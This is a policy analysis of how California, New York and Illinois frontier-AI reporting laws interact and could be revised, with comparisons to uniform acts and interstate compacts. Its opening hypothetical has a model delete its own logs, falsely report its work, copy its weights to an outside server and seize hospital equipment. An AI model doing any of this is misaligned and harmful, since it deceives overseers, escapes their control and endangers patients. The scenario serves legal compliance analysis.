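Suppose a large developer in San Francisco uses a frontier model internally to write code. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity logs. All three reporting laws should be in force by then.

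| Time | What the company learns | What the laws require |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Monday 9 a.m. | The logs have gaps | Nothing yet |
| Hour 10, Monday 7 p.m. | The model deleted the entries and wrote a false account of its work | Possibly a report to New York and Illinois by hour 82, Thursday 7 p.m. |
| Hour 26, Tuesday 11 a.m. | During the gaps, it copied its weights to an outside server | A report to New York and Illinois by hour 98, Friday 11 a.m., at the latest |
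| Hour 30, Tuesday 3 p.m. | The copy is running and has control of a hospital's equipment | Disclosure to an appropriate authority by hour 54, Wednesday 3 p.m. |
| Hour 122, Saturday 11 a.m. | The investigation confirms the whole sequence | A report to California by February 21 on the company's most generous reading |

State agencies could apply the same wording differently. Suppose a company's model has deceived it to defeat monitoring, outside any test. The company's lawyers must decide whether this is a critical safety incident. An incident of this kind also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", which deleted logs may or may not show. New York's office could decide that the 72-hour reporting period started at hour 10, while Illinois's agencies could choose hour 26, which is 16 hours later.

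New York's clause has another ambiguity. The 72 hours can run from a determination or from a reasonable belief, so a company could claim that it may choose whichever is later. That was surely not the intention, since the sponsor's account in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the reasonable-belief rule as an advance on California's. Illinois removed the determination option, so companies cannot make this argument there.

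California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. The report is due on February 17 if discovery happened on Tuesday, or on February 21 if it happened only when the investigation ended.

The urgent deadline is simpler because each law lets the developer disclose an imminent danger to any authority appropriate to the incident, including a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. One call to the FBI on Tuesday afternoon should satisfy all three laws, though the hospital would need a call too. The company should still file the ordinary reports, since none of the laws clearly waives them after an urgent disclosure.

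Meeting the strictest deadline satisfies the others, provided the company sends the report to every agency, because a report to New York does not count as a report to California. If the company treats hour 10 as the start and files with all four agencies by Thursday evening, it is on time under every reading. It can use one document, because each state asks for the date, a short description and why the event qualifies. If the investigation later finds more, all three laws allow an amended report.

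Being late in California, New York and Illinois could cost up to $3 million for a first violation, with a maximum of $1 million in each state. A later violation in all three could cost up to $7 million, because the maximum rises to $3 million in New York and Illinois but stays at $1 million in California.

Even if the company files on time with all four agencies, it must still follow its own framework's plan for shutting down a runaway copy.

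### What California changed in September 2026

Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on September 9, 2026. Neither amended SB 53.

SB 813 concerns private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating them as "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire such an organization. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

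Early versions of SB 813 were much more ambitious than the final law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's successive summaries, shows that one version would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state AI standards and safety commission. Legislators removed the certification scheme and the presumption, and then the commission. Under the final law, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case.

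AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must avoid interests that would impair their independence and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer violations to the attorney general.

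The template has not changed, although related law has expanded. A state that copies SB 53 in 2027 will get the 2025 text, including the gap that left OpenAI with no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. To reproduce California's full approach, the state would have to copy three statutes, two of which depend on an agency that can write standards.

California's other AI measures that month don't change this. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (September 30, 2026) summarizes measures on workplace surveillance, medical decisions, deepfakes and gene synthesis, among other subjects. It mentions strengthening the "California AI Transparency Act", but that is a separate law about labeling AI-generated content.

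California may have borrowed auditing language back from Illinois. Both SB 813 and the Illinois audit section let auditors accept payment from the company they examine but forbid making "any payment or the amount of any payment" depend on the result. Illinois enacted those words first, though the two bills could have drawn on a common source. Either way, the states now share language on auditing as well as on SB 53's original subjects.

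AB 1405 could also apply to the Illinois audits. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that examines controls needed "for compliance with state law". If California's agency reads AB 1405 the same way and counts other states' laws as "state law", an auditor who visits a San Francisco developer in 2029 to check its compliance with Illinois law would have to register in California. If "state law" means only California's, the registry wouldn't cover most frontier audits, because California doesn't require them. The agency can adopt regulations, and it would be sensible to settle this before 2029.

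### Additions and conflicts

If one state's law only adds a duty, a company can obey both states' laws by meeting that duty too. This doesn't work when the laws conflict. For example, a company that sends everyone the same breach letter can't follow both the Massachusetts and California rules.

Nearly all the differences between the three AI laws are added requirements, so a developer can meet them all at once. It can write its framework in the detail New York requires, report within 72 hours, hire the auditor Illinois requires, file a disclosure statement every year and follow California's whistleblower rules for its whole staff, and no state will punish it for doing so. If California accepts a federal reporting rule and Illinois rejects it for lacking audits, the developer can file an extra report in Illinois. This is why the GW Regulatory Studies Center can describe the three laws together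 as "a coherent compliance regime", although each has parts the others lack.

Two provisions come closer to a conflict. One lets a developer redact published documents to comply with "federal or state law". Illinois capitalizes "State", which in its statutes normally means Illinois. On that reading, the clause would not cover a redaction that another state, such as Texas, required. The problem is hypothetical because no state has yet forbidden what these laws require, and Illinois could fix it by making the "S" lowercase.

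The other is about secret work for the federal government. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. New York and Illinois did not copy that sentence. Suppose a developer runs a model for the Defense Department under a contract that forbids discussing failures with outsiders, and the model deceives its operators in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. California would excuse the developer from reporting to the extent that the contract forbids it. New York and Illinois would still require a report within 72 hours, and the redaction clause wouldn't help because it covers only published documents. The developer might win by arguing that federal law overrides the state duty, but it would have three days to decide whether to rely on that argument.

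## How each route revises the law when the technology changes

The text that California, New York and Illinois share needed correcting within a year because its definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported OpenAI's request for an amendment on August 22, when California's legislature had little more than a week left in its session. California's SB 53 had not changed by September 30, which *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (WilmerHale, 2026) gives as the governor's deadline for signing bills.

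An amendment passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, about 18 months after the attack, and would apply only in California. California looks likely to change its law. On November 18, the governor's office announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect the state to need better information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. States that have passed matching laws therefore need a way to change them together.

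### Replacing the 10^26 threshold

The computing threshold may be the next part to go out of date. Legislators used the number of training operations as a stand-in for danger because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took just over 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026 and 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. The law would not cover the later versions, even though they would be just as capable.

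The Institute for Law & AI (2025) warned in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of DeepSeek's latest models, which fell below the threshold although federal testers had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

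A legislature could replace the number with a test of what a model can do. For example, it could define a frontier model as one that, with its safeguards turned off, reaches a set score on an approved test of weapons design, cyberattack or evading human control. Those are roughly the dangers already listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. Consider two models from large developers:

| Model | Training operations | Result on the capability test | Covered now? | Covered under the new test? |
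|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an older model | 2 × 10^26 | Below the set score | Yes | No |
| B, a newer and more efficient one | 4 × 10^25 | Above the set score | No | Yes |

The new test puts the duties on the more dangerous model, but it is harder to apply. California's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, directs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to consider whether people can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, how simple the question is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A capability test does badly on the first of these because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It also gives a developer whose model is near the threshold a reason to test carelessly.

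A compromise would require testing for any model above, say, 10^25 operations and apply the full duties to those that reach a set score on the tests. Large developers already set capability thresholds in their own frameworks, so they could offer some experience, but a statute would need one threshold for all of them.

Now suppose that somebody had a finished proposal on January 1, 2027, and that all three states liked it.

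### Amending the copied statutes

If states copied a statute, each legislature would have to pass its own amendment to update it. Each amendment would have to rewrite at least two definitions, because all three laws define a frontier developer partly by the computing threshold.

The first round of legislation is the best guide to how long this would take. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), SB 53 became law 265 days after its introduction on January 7, 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 about 18 months after SB 53 was introduced. At the same pace, all three states would have the new test by the middle of 2028. A short amendment could move faster. New York's governor signed the state's chapter amendment 80 days after it was published, although the two sides had already finished bargaining.

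Revising the law could also take longer if each legislature waited for its own agency's advice. California's first recommendations on definitions are due by January 1, 2027, New York's first report is due in January 2028, and Illinois's is due in January 2029, so Illinois might not act until mid-2029.

Even with this delay, copying is a reasonable way to close gaps, but it is a poor way to remove duties that have outlived their purpose. Suppose California adopts the capability test and New York and Illinois do not. The developer of Model B has to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, which improves disclosure for the whole country. But the developer of Model A still has to report its incidents in New York and Illinois, which still count operations. It gets full relief only when the last of the three states changes its law.

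### The Commercial Code and digital assets

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) amended the text of the Uniform Commercial Code in 2022 to cover cryptocurrency and similar assets, for which the code had no good rules. Previously, if a borrower pledged bitcoin to a lender and then sold it, the buyer could not be sure of owning it free of the lender's claim. The amendments created a category called "controllable electronic records". Someone who buys such a record in good faith, and gets control of it without notice of a competing claim, generally takes it free of that claim.

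The ULC and its partner, the American Law Institute, started work on the 2022 UCC amendments in 2019 (LexisNexis, *Wide-Ranging 2022 Amendments To The UCC Ready For Adoption By State Legislatures*, 2023). The institute approved them in May 2022, and the ULC did so in July (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). By October 14, 2024, 27 months after the ULC's approval, 25 states had adopted the amendments and nine others had bills to do so (Mondaq, *Whoa, We're Half Way There*, 2024). New York's governor signed them on December 5, 2025 (Martinez, *New York adopts 2022 UCC amendments*, 2025).

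Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025) counted 32 other states that had enacted the amendments at that point, while Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *Enactment of the Digital Assets Amendments* (2026) counted 33. By either count, about two-thirds of the states had acted in nearly three and a half years. New York's version took effect in June 2026, about seven years after drafting began, and it adopts the text only "in modified form", according to Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026).

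Some of the delay came from a dispute about central bank digital currency. The amendments changed the code's definition of "money" so that it could include a digital currency created by a government but would exclude existing cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, even if a country later adopted them. In March 2023 Governor Kristi Noem of South Dakota vetoed a bill containing the amendments, arguing that it put cryptocurrency at a disadvantage and made it easier to introduce a federal digital currency. Florida wrote an exclusion for central bank digital currency into its own code that May, before it adopted the amendments.

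Supporters replied that a state's commercial code cannot create a federal currency and that the definition only settles how private transactions work. They were right about the text, but a governor could still veto it. People who see an "approved test" for AI models as the start of government licensing might react similarly, even if the act let developers release a model regardless of its score.

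A state can also fall behind by more than one set of amendments. Tennessee's SB 1859 (FastDemocracy, 2026) would adopt the 2022 amendments and an earlier set from 2018. The bill was in a Senate committee in February 2026.

If a uniform frontier AI act existed, the ULC could debate the new definition in July 2027 and approve it in July 2028. The fastest states could pass it in the spring of 2029. At the pace of the digital assets amendments, half the states would have it by October 2030, and New York would follow in December 2031. Those amendments revised the Commercial Code, and legislatures usually treat such revisions as routine, so changes to an AI act could well take longer. In the meantime, state law would be less uniform, because some states would use the new definition and others the old one.

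The ULC could avoid most of this by leaving the number out of the act and having an agency in each state set the test. The law could then change in months, but each state's agency could choose a different test.

### What a compact commission can change by vote

A compact commission could be much faster. An AI commission that used the insurance compact's rules on comments, votes and notice could put a finished proposal into force by the summer of 2027, and the rule would change in every member state on the same day.

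| Route | What has to happen after January 1, 2027 | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied statutes | Three legislatures pass amendments | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Uniform act | The ULC debates the text at two annual meetings, then each state enacts it | Spring 2029 | December 2031 in New York |
| Compact | The commission takes comments and votes | Summer 2027 | No change in a state that opts out |

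Only the first row describes existing laws. States would need several years to set up either of the arrangements in the other two rows, so neither could meet the date listed for it for this change. The compact's advantage would come with later revisions.

It might also fail in court. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court considered a $500,000 life insurance policy that Amica had issued to Martin Fisher in January 2014, with Michael Wertz as the beneficiary. The policy excluded suicide within the first two years, as the insurance compact's standard allowed, but a Colorado statute let insurers refuse payment on that ground only in the first year. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, nearly 14 months after the policy began, and Amica refused to pay.

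A federal trial court sided with Amica. A federal appeals court then asked Colorado's Supreme Court whether the state's legislature could give the commission power to approve policies that differed from state statute. The Colorado court said it could not, because only the legislature can make law under the state's constitution. The legislature can let an agency fill in the details of a statute, but letting the commission override a statute would hand over lawmaking power.

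Amica argued that Colorado could have opted out of the standard. The court replied that an opt-out would apply only to the future, so the improper rule would still have governed in the meantime. The commission might also adopt a standard while the legislature was out of session. Colorado's insurance commissioner had a vote, but that did not help Amica's argument because a commissioner cannot repeal a statute.

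Congress had not approved the compact, and this mattered to the ruling. In the cases Amica cited, compact rules had overridden state law because Congress had approved the compacts, which gave their rules the force of federal law. The Colorado court limited its ruling to compacts without congressional approval and to rules that conflict with a Colorado statute.

The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement* warns that other states have similar limits on delegation. The commission's governance committee prepared a statement arguing that Congress had impliedly consented in 2006, when it authorized the District of Columbia to join an insurance compact and delegate the necessary power to a joint commission. The commission had not made this argument in *Amica* because it learned of the 2006 law's possible significance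 only when it reviewed the issue after the ruling. The commission also set out to reduce conflicts between its standards and state statutes.

The argument about consent is plausible but far from certain. Congress knew about the compact and did not object, and the US Supreme Court has accepted tacit consent before. But the 2006 law is only about the District, which may simply have needed permission to join. A frontier AI compact would not have even this evidence of consent.

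Suppose an AI commission adopted the capability test while a member state's statute still used the 10^26 threshold. The developer of Model B could refuse to file anything, arguing as Wertz did that a commission cannot change a statute. The drafters could reduce this risk by leaving the number out of the statutes. Each legislature would define a frontier model as one that meets the commission's test, and specify which dangers it must measure and what evidence the commission needs before revising the test. *Amica* does not rule this out. The court discussed an earlier case in which Colorado's highway department could set different speed limits after a traffic study, because the legislature had told it to choose reasonable and safe limits.

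### What the agencies can already change

None of the three AI laws lets an agency replace the 10^26 threshold. They differ in what else an agency can do.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends changes | Department of Technology | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general |
| First report due | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
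| Subject of the recommendations | Three definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers | Any part of the act | Any part of the act |
| Power to make rules | To designate federal reporting rules | General power to implement the act | No general power in the act |

California considered faster methods and rejected them. Under SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, an agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the department to answer opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Any change now requires a new statute.

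The California Department of Technology took public suggestions on the three definitions until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. "Critical safety incident" is not among the three, so the required review does not cover the gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack. The department must also recommend following any federal definition to the extent that it fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress defined frontier models, this requirement could bring California's definition into line with the federal one, though the state legislature would still have to agree.

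New York gave its office much more power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's rulemaking authority "broad". The New York State Senate's text of the act lets the office consider further reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency, including requirements for information after an incident. The office could probably use this power to make developers report serious intrusions during testing. If a company objected that the legislature had already defined a critical safety incident, the office could answer that it was creating a separate report, which the act seems to allow.

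New York could therefore close the Hugging Face gap in 2027 without a new law, but California and Illinois would still have the old rule. A state can now depart from the shared text without a legislative vote.

An act of the Illinois General Assembly lets the state's emergency management agency decide what information goes into a developer's disclosure statement. The agency must also list on its website any federal rules it accepts as a substitute for the state's.

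All three laws also contain duties that can change when an outside standard does. A large developer's framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If the federal standards institute published a better way to test AI models for cyberattack skills, developers would have to consider it when they next reviewed their frameworks. That would affect all three states at once. But the duty is weak, because a company can describe its approach to a standard without adopting all of it.

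Federal incident-reporting rules could have a stronger effect. If a state accepted a federal rule as a substitute for its own, developers that relied on the federal rule would follow later changes to it, as long as it stayed at least roughly as strict. But Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI reporting law that states could designate.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* suggests tying the definition of the frontier to shared national and international standards. This would spare developers separate tests such as the spending test in Michigan's bill. A state could copy the current version of a standard with little risk, but automatically adopting all future versions is riskier because courts in some states treat that as giving away the legislature's power, much as Colorado's did in *Amica*.

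### Cooperation without a compact

The agencies could share forms without any new law. All three statutes require the reporting system to ask for the same basic facts, including whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California already takes reports through its Cybersecurity Integration Center. New York and Illinois could copy California's form before their reporting duties begin in January 2027, and add a box for when the developer first reasonably believed that an incident had occurred.

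A shared form could also include a common reference number for each incident. Each state will publish anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, so an incident that a developer reports to all three will appear in three sets of totals, and readers could mistake it for three incidents. The agencies could also agree on a file format, since Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form.

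As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued a joint form or joint guidance. This is weak evidence about their intentions, because two of them have not yet received a report.

State financial regulators have managed this kind of cooperation. In 2008, they opened a shared online system for licensing mortgage companies, with New York among the first seven states to use it. Each state still made its own licensing decisions. Later that year, Congress passed a law that pushed the remaining states to join, so voluntary cooperation explains the system's start better than its spread to the whole country. New York's AI office is part of the department that uses this system.

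In April 2025, California's privacy agency and the attorneys general of seven states, including California, Colorado and Indiana, announced a consortium to share expertise and coordinate privacy investigations. That September, California's agency joined the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut in checking whether companies were honoring a browser signal that tells websites not to sell a person's data. The three states' privacy laws differed, but all of them required companies to honor the signal. The three AI laws are much more alike than those privacy laws, and attorneys general enforce all of them.

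Guidance would be harder to share than forms. The agencies could publish examples of deception that does or does not demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and New York could adopt them as a regulation. California might have to present them as informal advice, because its agencies generally have to go through formal rulemaking before applying a general interpretation of a statute, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services express rulemaking power only for designating federal rules.

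Confidential reports are even harder to share, because California and Illinois may not be allowed to send theirs to another state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page mentions the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which circulates warnings about cyberattacks. California could use a similar channel to describe a new kind of AI failure without naming the developer, but New York's investigators would still have to get the full report from the company.

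## Who drafts the text and why some proposals fail

In the summer of 1999 the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) approved two acts for electronic commerce. Forty-nine states eventually adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, but only two adopted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). The ULC approved both within weeks of each other, so its general reputation and methods can't explain why UCITA failed.

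### Four technology acts

**UCITA** set rules for licensing software, online databases and other digital products. It began as a new article of the Uniform Commercial Code. According to *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* (Scott, 2002), the American Law Institute (ALI) refused to approve it because the software and information industry had dominated the drafting and produced a "seller-friendly" statute. The ULC continued without the ALI and renamed the text UCITA.

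The main dispute was about terms that a buyer sees only after paying. Suppose a manufacturer in Iowa buys an accounting program and, during installation, has to click "I agree" on a license under which the software company owes nothing if a bug corrupts the payroll. UCITA would generally have made that license binding. Consumer groups and large companies that buy a lot of software objected.

Virginia and Maryland had adopted the act by April 2000, but two years later no other state had followed, according to WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground*. Some states passed laws to keep UCITA out, which left state law on software contracts less uniform than before. Wiggin and Dana's *E-commerce* (2003) lists Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia among the states with these "bomb shelter" laws, which protected residents whose software licenses chose the law of a UCITA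 state. The Iowa manufacturer could escape the act even after clicking to accept a license that chose Virginia law.

The ULC amended UCITA to answer its critics, but withdrew it from debate at the American Bar Association in February 2003 and stopped promoting it to states that August, according to *Contracts*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

**The digital assets act** failed at first but later succeeded. In July 2014 the ULC approved a text that gave executors and other representatives access to the online accounts of people who had died or lost capacity, unless the owner had said otherwise. Legislators introduced it in 26 states, but only Delaware enacted it, according to Levin and Brooks in *Administration of Trusts And Estates in the Digital Age*. The ULC had consulted internet companies during the drafting and believed it had a consensus, but the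 companies' lobbyists then fought the bill across the country. NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook and Yahoo, wrote a rival bill that kept the contents of accounts closed unless the owner had expressly allowed access, and Virginia enacted it. A 2018 article on NetChoice's site says the ULC's original act "imploded in state legislative halls".

The ULC went back to a small group of the companies and negotiated what Levin and Brooks call a complete rewrite. If a woman died without leaving instructions about her email, the 2014 act allowed her son, as her executor, to read the messages. Under the 2015 act he can usually get only a catalog of them, and the email company can demand a court order and charge him a fee. If the company's terms of service forbid access by executors, he may get nothing.

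Google and Facebook endorsed the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. Twenty states passed it in 2016, a year with 67 enactments of uniform acts in all, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *Annual Report 2015/2016* (2016). Sidley's *The Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* (2022) put the total at 46 states by February 2022, and SevenPonds' *Does the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act Apply* gives the same number for 2025.

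**The Uniform Personal Data Protection Act** was the ULC's attempt at a general privacy law. The ULC approved it in July 2021 after two years of work, by 52 votes to 1, with Maine opposed. Troutman Pepper's *A Step Toward a Uniform State Privacy Law* (2021) noted that the act let people see and correct the data a company held about them but not have it deleted. Companies could use data without consent if the use was "compatible" with the reason they had collected it.

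Privacy advocates disliked the act. EFF called it "weak, confusing, and toothless", and Consumer Reports' *The Uniform Law Commission privacy model bill is a disaster* objected that it exempted behavioral advertising. Businesses didn't campaign for it either. On July 1, 2021, the National Association of Realtors (NAR) and more than forty other business groups sent the ULC a letter, summarized in NAR's *Coalition Letter to the Uniform Law Commission* (2021). They praised much of the draft but warned that some states had already rejected similar enforcement provisions.

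Legislators introduced the act in Nebraska, Oklahoma and Washington, D.C., but none of the three had adopted it by December 2022, more than a year after the ULC finished it. That month, *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act* argued that the commission was the wrong body to propose a privacy law. Many states had already based their bills on Virginia's or California's statute, according to JD Supra's *Understanding the ULC's Model Privacy*. Virginia had enacted its law four months before the ULC approved the uniform act.

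**The automated vehicles act** also arrived late. Nevada had passed the first driverless-car law in 2011, and many other states had followed before the Uniform Law Commission finished its *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* in July 2019. The act offered states a way to fit driverless cars into traffic laws written for human drivers. It made an "automated driving provider", typically the company behind the technology, legally responsible for the car's driving.

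The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* called the text a step in the right direction but objected that, unlike laws in several states, it did not stop cities from writing their own rules. Few states, if any, have adopted the ULC's text, and states have continued to write their own laws. In 2025, legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills on autonomous vehicles, and four states and the District of Columbia enacted some, according to The Star's *With more self-driving cars on the road, US states put more rules* (2025).

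The digital assets act shows that the ULC can consult companies without reaching a deal with them. Outside observers can comment at ULC drafting meetings, but only commissioners on the committee vote, according to the Virginia Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation. An observer who loses an argument there can make it again in fifty state legislatures, so the ULC can't assume that a company that has stopped objecting will accept the finished act.

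### Schwartz and Scott's theory of private legislatures

In *The political economy of private legislatures* (1995), law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott offered a general explanation for what the ULC and ALI produce. They treated both bodies as "private legislatures", whose rules depend on their members' preferences and procedures as well as on legal expertise. They expected different results depending on who was lobbying.

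**If no outside group takes much interest**, the academics who write the drafts have the most influence, but they usually want more change than the typical member does. Suppose a professor proposes that sellers must refund any customer who finds a defect within 90 days. A business lawyer can see what that would cost clients and votes no. If the professor rewrites the draft to say that sellers must act "reasonably", nobody can tell who will lose, so it passes and judges have to decide what the word means. Scott thinks this is why the code's original article on sales relied so heavily on terms such as good faith and unconscionability.

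If one organized group dominates the drafting, the rules tend to be precise and to favor that group. Precise rules leave judges little room to undo the group's gains. Schwartz and Scott thought banks and other lenders had shaped the code's rules on checks and secured loans in this way.

**If strong groups oppose each other**, each can block what the other wants, and the drafting body either adopts a vague compromise or leaves the law alone. Scott's main example is the attempt to revise the article on sales. After more than a decade of work, the ULC voted 89 to 53 in August 2001 to reject the amendments. It approved a reduced version a year later. That version began the revision that the ULC withdrew in 2011 because no state had enacted it.

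Schwartz and Scott did not think the ULC should close. They thought it did useful technical work on subjects where people agreed about the underlying values and the law created no big winners or losers. Scott later added that a uniform act can also pass easily when it benefits a small, organized group at the expense of many scattered people.

Charles Mooney, another commercial law professor, doubted that the model predicted much. His *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"* drew on earlier critics who had found no evidence that drafting committee members represented interest groups, and who pointed out that experts may favor revision simply because they want better law. Schwartz replied in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures* that no critic had produced a rival theory that predicted the results as well. Both sides had limited evidence. Schwartz and Scott admitted in 1995 that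 theirs was mostly anecdote and impression from business law.

How well does the theory fit the four technology acts? It explains their contents better than their success.

UCITA had clear rules that favored the industry most active in drafting it, as Schwartz and Scott's model would predict when one group dominates. But software customers were organized too, and the ULC approved the act anyway. The deadlock came later, in the American Bar Association and the state legislatures. Scott counted the episode as support for the model, but it supports the model only if the model also covers what happens after the ULC votes.

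The privacy act fits Schwartz and Scott's theory fairly well. Businesses and consumer groups wanted opposite things, and the ULC based the act on a vague idea of compatible use. General Counsel News' *A Critique of the Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* called it "spare and loose". But Schwartz and Scott also predict vague rules when academics dominate, so the act's vagueness doesn't show which process produced it.

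The 2014 version of the digital assets act stalled, but the two sides reached a deal within about a year, which would not have happened if opposing groups had simply been deadlocked. The deal does resemble Scott's uncomfortable case. It gave the companies clear protections, and the people who lost access were future heirs, who had no lobby because hardly anyone knows in advance that they will need a dead parent's emails. A privacy advocate could answer that the account owners gained, since many people would not want their children reading their messages. Once the organized opposition had gone, 46 states passed the revised act.

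Timing matters too, and the theory barely covers it. To adopt even a perfectly balanced act on driverless cars, many states would have had to replace laws they had just passed. A ULC act on frontier AI would face the same problem in California, New York and Illinois, and would also have to satisfy both the largest developers and the safety groups. If the commission tried, it would do well to get explicit commitments from both before approving a text.

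### Model bills and who supplies them

An interest group can write a model bill and give it to a sympathetic legislator without going through the ULC's public meetings, and voters may never learn who wrote it. The 2019 investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity tried to measure how often this happens and found more than 10,000 copied bills.

The two newspapers collected model legislation from interest groups and used a computer program to search state bills for long passages that matched it. More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited particular industries. Their names could be misleading. The Asbestos Transparency Act, for example, made it harder for people made ill by asbestos to recover money from companies. The Center for Public Integrity separately searched for identical phrases in different states' bills and traced some of them to their source.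 This method can find copying even when nobody has published the original.

Roughly four out of five of the copied bills failed, so a finished text is far from enough to pass a law. The program would miss a bill that reworded a group's idea, and a match doesn't show whether the sponsor copied out of laziness or because the text was good.

Legislators seem to copy more when they have less help. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), studied bills from ALEC, the association of state legislators and businesses, and found that states were more likely to enact them when legislators had less time and fewer resources for policy work. That agrees with Jansa, Hansen and Gray's finding about borrowed wording. It doesn't explain New York and Illinois, which openly copied California's SB 53 despite having large professional staffs. But it suggests that whoever brings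 a finished AI bill to a smaller state will have more influence over the result than anyone had in New York or Illinois.

Trade groups are already offering candidates for model bills. Nebraska's governor signed LB 525, a law on chatbots and children, on April 14, 2026. It requires chatbot operators to tell minors that they are talking to AI, guard against sexually explicit or manipulative conversations, and have a plan for users who mention self-harm. That August, a site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, published Wham (2026), *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*. Wham praises the law's exceptions for voice assistants and business tools, its protection of AI model developers from liability for what other companies build, and its enforcement by the attorney general alone.

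Legislators could have chosen very different models that year. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Oregon's chatbot law lets individuals sue, while Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, among other things, and allowed lawsuits for $150,000 in damages. Engine advocates for start-ups, so it had its own reasons to dislike both laws. The association's recommendation is much more open than the copying that the newspapers found, because the association's name is on the site and anyone can read Nebraska's statute. Still, an industry that promotes the state law it likes best gets many of the benefits of writing a model bill, along with the credibility of a text that a legislature has already passed.

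### Why Colorado's AI law did not spread

Before SB 53, the leading template for state AI law was the Colorado AI Act, an anti-discrimination law passed in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment, medical care or something similarly important. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also needed a risk management program and had to assess each system's likely effects. For example, a Denver hospital that used software to rank job applicants would have had to study whether the rankings put older applicants at a disadvantage.

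State legislators had coordinated on the idea through a multistate AI policy working group. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, helped lead the group and sponsored a similar bill in his own state. Its members came from both parties. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* names Katie Fry Hester of Maryland and Michelle Lopes Maldonado of Virginia, both Democrats, as members, and reports that Republicans from Texas, Kentucky, Alaska and Montana signed one of the group's open letters. The group gave legislators some of what the ULC offers, including shared expertise and a common vocabulary, without the years of drafting.

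The bill failed twice in Connecticut. Virginia's legislature passed Maldonado's version in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it, arguing that it would burden smaller firms and start-ups most. Colorado's legislators postponed their law, then replaced it after xAI and the Justice Department sued. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Engine describes it as a notice and disclosure law without the old duty of care, risk programs or impact assessments.

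| | Colorado AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
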